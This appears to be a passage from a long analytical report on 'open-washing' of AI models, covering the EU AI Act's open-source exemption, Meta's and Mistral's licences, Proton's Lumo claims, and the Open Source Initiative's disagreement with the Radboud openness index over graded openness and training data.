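Mistral Large 3 has a better case because its licence meets the conditions. The missing data does not disqualify it, but the model's size might. It uses 41 billion of its 675 billion weights at a time, so by the same estimate it would cross the threshold if trained on about 41 trillion tokens. Mistral's announcement does not give the number used. The smaller models in the family, with at most 14 billion weights, would almost certainly stay below the threshold, so they could qualify without a published dataset if Mistral supplies the required information about architecture and use.

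Mistral would still have to publish a summary of the training content. Four months after Large 3's release, the model's entry in the index reported no information on data. If that was correct, Mistral had not yet met this duty. However, Mistral's announcement directs customers to technical documentation on a separate governance site, which the assessors may have missed.

Mistral Large 4 would probably not be exempt, because the guidelines also rule out licences that require a separate commercial agreement for specific uses.

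### Did the exemption lead companies to say "open source"?

The evidence for this is mostly circumstantial. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse inferred a motive from the draft law and the companies' marketing. They predicted that companies would lobby for the openness criteria that are easiest to meet, and wrote that this was "likely one of the reasons" why Meta and Mistral branded open weights as open source. They cited no company document linking the label to the exemption.

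The programmer Simon Willison reached a similar view in *Maybe Meta's Llama claims to be open source* (April 2025). He used Google's Gemini model to find the Act's passages on open source and checked some of them against the text. Willison, who is not a lawyer, found it credible that the exemption was part of Meta's reason for calling Llama open source, because the Act does not require a licence to meet the OSI's definition. Three months later, the Commission's guidelines weakened this argument by ruling out user thresholds.

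The timing also makes the exemption less likely to have been the original motive. Meta called Llama 2 open source in July 2023, a year before the EU published the final Act. It may have been following the negotiations, but the practice predates them. In an update to the post, Willison passes on Steve O'Grady's objection that Facebook had already misused the term in 2017 for React, its web programming library, which had a custom licence. The news page that carries Liesenfeld's post on Mistral also lists an article tracing open-washing to 2018, when Google marketed its language model BERT as open source.

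Meta's licensing does not suggest that it was intent on qualifying either. After the Act was final, Meta kept the user threshold in Llama 3.2 and added the exclusion of EU residents. Before the guidelines came out, though, it could still have hoped that the label would be enough.

Meta released the small Muse Glimmer model under Apache 2.0 in the same month that the Commission gained the power to impose fines, which fits the theory that Meta wants the exemption. Mistral, by contrast, then released its flagship model, Large 4, under a licence that probably forfeits the exemption. But if Large 4 exceeds the threshold for systemic risk, it could never have qualified, and the licence is not evidence of Mistral's motives.

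## What have companies and the Open Source Initiative replied?

Few companies have replied directly to Liesenfeld and Dingemanse. Google and Microsoft each gave *Nature* a statement about the 2024 survey, and Proton, a European internet company that markets itself on privacy, replied to a post by Dingemanse about its chatbot. Meta did not comment. It has defended the "open source" label mainly against criticism from the OSI. The OSI also disagrees with Liesenfeld and Dingemanse about how to define open source AI.

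### Google and Microsoft

A Google spokesperson told Gibney that the company is "precise about the language" it uses and calls its Gemma model open rather than open source. The spokesperson added that existing open source concepts "can't always be directly applied to AI systems". Google's choice of term addresses the charge of misusing "open source", but Liesenfeld also objects to "open" as an empty marketing term.

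Microsoft's spokesperson said that the company tries to state precisely which parts of a model it makes available, and how fully. The spokesperson said that Microsoft publishes models, code, tools and datasets because outside developers and researchers help to advance the technology. The survey found no code or training data for Orca 2, the Microsoft model in *Nature*'s table. Neither company disputes any of its marks in the statements that Gibney quotes.

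### Proton's answer about Lumo

Proton launched its AI assistant, Lumo, in July 2025. It advertised Lumo with the line "my code is fully open source", and said that anyone could therefore verify that the assistant was private and that Proton did not train on customers' data. On 29 August, Dingemanse called Lumo the least open "open" assistant the team had ever added to the index. Dingemanse had found no weights, training data or data sheet, and could not tell which language models Lumo used. Dingemanse also said that Proton's comparison table was definitely wrong to credit DeepSeek with public source code.

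Proton replied on Bluesky that "Lumo isn't a model; it uses open models", including the one that Dingemanse's post had presented as the most open. It pointed to its privacy policy, which listed Mistral's Nemo and Mistral Small 3, the Allen Institute's OLMo 2, and OpenHands, a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen.

Dingemanse answered on 1 September that the only open source code the team had found was for Lumo's mobile and web apps. Dingemanse wrote that calling the assistant open source on that basis was a bit like calling Windows open source because Microsoft has a public repository for one Windows program, Windows Terminal. Proton had not published the system prompt (the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's question) or the method for choosing which model handles a query. Lumo could therefore be no more open than the least open model behind it. Dingemanse left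 the rating unchanged and invited Proton to submit documentation, but conceded that Lumo might prove "not enough of a unified system to merit inclusion".

The index probably isn't a good fit for Lumo. Most of the index's features, such as base model weights and fine-tuning data, describe a single model, and Proton cannot publish Mistral's training data. The weights of the models on Proton's list are available from the companies that made them. Yet in August 2026, almost a year after Proton had pointed to that list, Lumo still ranked last of 123 systems, with its base model marked "Undisclosed". A separate ranking of services would suit Lumo better, and could cover server code, the system prompt, routing, and whether users learn which model answered them.

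Dingemanse was right about Proton's claim, though. Outsiders can use the apps' code to check what the apps send to Proton, but not what Proton's servers do with a conversation afterwards, including whether they use it for training.

### Meta's defence of the label

When Meta launched Llama 2, Mark Zuckerberg argued in a statement quoted by Fortune that "Open source drives innovation because it enables many more developers to build". In a July 2024 letter, he added that "selling access" to Llama models was not Meta's business model. According to *Meta has revenue sharing agreements with Llama AI model hosts, filing reveals* (2025), a later court filing showed that Meta received a percentage of what some hosting companies earned from Llama's users. Meta therefore did earn money from access, but the amount may be trivial for a company of its size, so the filing does not prove Zuckerberg wrong.

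Meta became more specific in 2024, when the OSI circulated drafts of its Open Source AI Definition. According to The Decoder's *Meta accused of "open washing" AI models, clashing with open-source purists*, which relies on reporting by The Economist, Meta objected to a yes-or-no test. It argued that large language models are so costly and complex that openness should be a spectrum, and developers should decide for themselves how to release their models. It also said that few models met the OSI's definition and that none of those was state of the art. Ali Farhadi, head of the Allen Institute for AI, praised the Llama models as a step in the right direction but said "they are just not open source".

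Meta's point about the state of the art has held up fairly well, since none of the sixteen notable releases that Mozilla compared in 2026 met the OSI's requirement on data. But this shows only that the standard is demanding, which is no reason to call models that fall short of it "open source".

The appeal to a spectrum is more awkward for Liesenfeld, who also says that openness comes in degrees. But he and Dingemanse grade the models themselves and publish the marks with evidence that outsiders can dispute, and Llama does badly. Meta wanted each developer to choose its own place on the spectrum, and it kept calling its own releases "open source".

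Meta was still calling Llama open source in 2025, when it sponsored a Linux Foundation study on the economics of open source AI and promoted the results with the phrase "open source AI models, like Llama". Amanda Brock of OpenUK objected in ITPro's *Meta faces new 'open washing' accusations with AI whitepaper* that Llama is not open source under any definition, mainly because its licence restricts commercial use. Meta tells developers that the licence is "permissive", with some restrictions to help ensure responsible use. In software, "permissive" usually refers to licences such as Apache 2.0 that impose very few conditions. Responsible use might explain the ban on military applications, but it is hardly a reason to refuse automatic rights to companies with more than 700 million users.

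### Meta's releases in 2026

Meta has since become more careful about using the term "open source" and less willing to share its best models. The first model in its new Muse Spark series was closed when it came out in April 2026, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). In September Meta released version 1.3 without deciding whether to publish its weights. On 15 October it released the weights of a version based on the older 1.2, called Muse Spark Open.

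Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the model as "open-weight" and never as open source. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse had asked for this term, although nothing in the announcement suggests that they influenced the choice. The change is incomplete, because in August Davison described Meta as "open sourcing the model weights" of Muse Glimmer, which again conflates open weights with open source.

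The new licence clearly follows Llama's. Riley (2026) reports in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* that developers may adapt the model and build it into their own software without paying. The licence requires products to carry a label naming the model and forbids military and critical infrastructure uses. Companies that sell access to the model need a separate agreement once their gross revenue passes $20 million in twelve months. Nathan Lambert, who had questioned the "open source" label when Llama 2 came out, reads the threshold as $20 million a month. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, adds that the conditions also cover the model's outputs and anything derived from it, which makes it unclear whether developers can safely train other models on its text. He thinks the use policy alone makes the model "extremely not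 open-source" by software standards.

Meta kept its most advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. In *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Kitson (2026) reports that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said that for security and performance reasons the company generally does not open source its most advanced technology. Kitson contrasts this with Zuckerberg's recent suggestion that it could be dangerous if competitors kept their most powerful models secret. Kitson also links Muse Spark Open to the EU's exemption for open source models, but the separate agreement for hosting companies would probably disqualify it.

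### Do software definitions fit AI?

Google and Meta argue that rules written for software do not transfer neatly to AI, and they are right. OpenForum Europe, a think tank that supports the OSI, agrees and adds that AI models depend on data their developers often do not control. The OSI needed a second definition because its first did not settle what "open source" means for AI.

If it is unclear what "open source" means for AI, companies have a reason to avoid the term, as Google says it did with Gemma. That uncertainty also affects only the parts of a model that have no counterpart in software. A licence that excludes certain companies or trades restricts users in the same way whether it covers a spreadsheet program or model weights. Meta showed that it could do without such restrictions when it released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0.

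### Reasons to withhold training data

The case for withholding data is stronger. Dingemanse told Gibney that revealing everything about a model can expose a company to commercial or legal risks. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the lawsuit that produced the filing on revenue sharing, the plaintiffs accuse Meta of training Llama on hundreds of terabytes of pirated e-books. Even a developer that obtained every text lawfully might have no right to republish it. Meta also trained Llama 4 partly on people's conversations with its chatbot, and publishing those would seriously breach their privacy.

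Companies also have a commercial reason to withhold training data. The Open Source Initiative, citing Mozilla's figures, says open models account for 20% of AI use by volume of text but only 4% of revenue. A company that earns little from its weights may not want to give its rivals the data as well.

These are reasons for not publishing the data, but they do not apply to everything else Meta withheld. Meta could have released Llama's training code or a data sheet without reproducing any books or conversations. It has not become much more informative about newer models. In the training account that Davison reproduces, Meta explains that Muse Glimmer, a small model, learned from Muse Spark's outputs on "a similar data mix", but it does not name any dataset.

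Meta publishes more for some of its other models, including Omnilingual ASR and MobileLLM, which the European Open Source AI Index ranked 16th and 17th in August 2026. Meta can therefore satisfy the Radboud assessors better than most developers do, but these models differ from Llama in ways that weaken the comparison. Omnilingual ASR turns speech into text, so its developers needed recordings rather than a large share of the web. MobileLLM is a language model, but the listed version has 950 million weights, and the largest Llama 3.1 has more than 400 times as many. A company risks much less by revealing how it made a model as small as MobileLLM. The ranking also combines many features, so a high place does not by itself prove that Meta published all the data.

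A fairer comparison is with larger language models from other developers. Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative, ranked second, while Llama 3.3 ranked 112th, although both have 70 billion weights. Size evidently does not prevent disclosure, but the Swiss developers may not share Meta's commercial position or its exposure to lawsuits over data it has already used.

### Are weights enough for most developers?

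In July 2026, Meta, Microsoft and other technology companies backed an open letter titled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". *Tech leaders clash over open source AI* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces the text. The signatories wrote that startups, universities and public bodies can build on open-weight models without training one from scratch. They said these organisations can keep control of their data, choose where to run the model, avoid depending on a single supplier, and save money by using smaller models for routine work. They also admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of them after release and modified versions are hard to trace.

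None of these benefits requires the original training data. For instance, a hospital that wants to run a model on its own computers needs the weights, a suitable licence and software to run it.

The Radboud team's own index shows how much people have done with weights alone. Of its 123 entries, 18 from other organisations list a version of Llama as their base model. Five start from the original Llama, six from Llama 2 and six from the Llama 3 series. The other is Poro, whose listed base has "Llama" in its name. Its developers include AMD Silo AI and the University of Turku's language group. None of the entries starts from Llama 4. The count is a poor measure of how many people use Llama, because the index covers only systems the team chose to assess. But Poro ranked 25th and OpenChat, built on Llama 3, ranked 26th, so Meta's weights have contributed to some comparatively open work.

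These systems show that outsiders can customize open-weight models, which contradicts half of *Nature*'s statement that outsiders cannot "inspect or customize" them. The tools for customizing have improved since. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced support for further training of Muse Spark Open on examples and by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers.

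*Nature* is closer to the truth than the industry letter about whether open-weight models can be inspected. The letter defines them as models that anyone can "download, inspect, modify, and run", but downloading the weights does not reveal what a model learned from. The letter also opens with the history of open source software, whose pioneers wanted developers to be able to study the code, and then moves to open weights as if they offered the same thing. Weights may well be what most developers need, but that doesn't make them open source. The lack of training data most affects people who audit models or study how training shapes them, a small group whose findings many others rely on.

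### Where the OSI disagrees with Liesenfeld

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) rejects Meta's description of Llama as "open source" as firmly as Liesenfeld does. In its second statement on Llama, the OSI wrote that nobody needs its new definition of open source AI to see that Llama's licence is not open source, and complained that people were "entangling" their objections to that definition with Meta's misuse of the term. The OSI disagrees with Liesenfeld and Dingemanse about whether openness has degrees and whether open source AI requires published data.

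Stefano Maffulli, who headed the OSI at the time, set out the first disagreement in *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*. Maffulli argued that a developer either gives users control over a technology or does not, and that a system that almost qualifies as open source should be classed with one that comes nowhere near. Companies had been obscuring this distinction for decades, Maffulli wrote, because the open source label is so valuable in the market, and cited Microsoft's Shared Source Initiative of the early 2000s as an example. The OSI's blog post *There are no "Degrees of Open"* extends the argument to all restrictions, including ethical ones, and so would rule out BloomZ's licence. Another participant in the forum discussion said that a scale of openness would give companies "even more surface area" for misleading claims.

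Meta's call for a spectrum lends some support to that warning. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse reply in the survey, in a passage quoted on the forum, that a single definition creates "a single pressure point" for corporate lobbyists, whereas a score with many parts is harder to subvert. That is only partly convincing, because a law that exempts only some models needs a cut-off, and companies can lobby over a cut-off on a scale just as they can over a definition. A scale is more useful for choosing between models. One of the two pointed out in the same discussion that researchers and teachers want to know about very open models even if their licences are restrictive. A pass-or-fail list would not distinguish those models from the others that fail.

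The second disagreement is about data. The OSI's definition requires enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system" from the same or similar data. In The New Stack's *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (2024), Ayah Bdeir, who led AI strategy at Mozilla, defends this standard as requiring more than many supposedly open source models provide. Carlo Piana, an OSI board member, argues that the definition should leave room for the understanding of AI to change. The definition also allows for legal obstacles to publishing data, which a strict requirement would not.

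Liesenfeld and Dingemanse consider data the area where openness lags furthest behind, and they warned during the drafting that a definition that was vague about it could be "toothless". A contributor to the OSI forum's *Case-in-Point* discussion feared that Meta might release a model that "just scrapes by", with only a few details of its own choosing as the "sufficient information". The final definition is worded more strictly than that, but compliance is hard to check. Outsiders can inspect a published dataset, but to prove that a description is good enough to build an equivalent model, somebody would have to build one, which would be very expensive for a model the size of Llama.

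So far the dispute has made little difference to which systems qualify. According to *The Open Source AI Definition used in the wild*, a post on the OSI's forum, reviewers tested the definition on about a dozen systems, and the developers of all those that qualified had released their training data. The post included a request for examples of systems whose training and data-processing code was published but whose data was not.

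OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* says that the definition "did not gain support" and that measuring each part of a model separately, as the Radboud team does, is probably the better approach. OpenUK is not neutral, since it published Liesenfeld's essay and its chief executive praised the survey.
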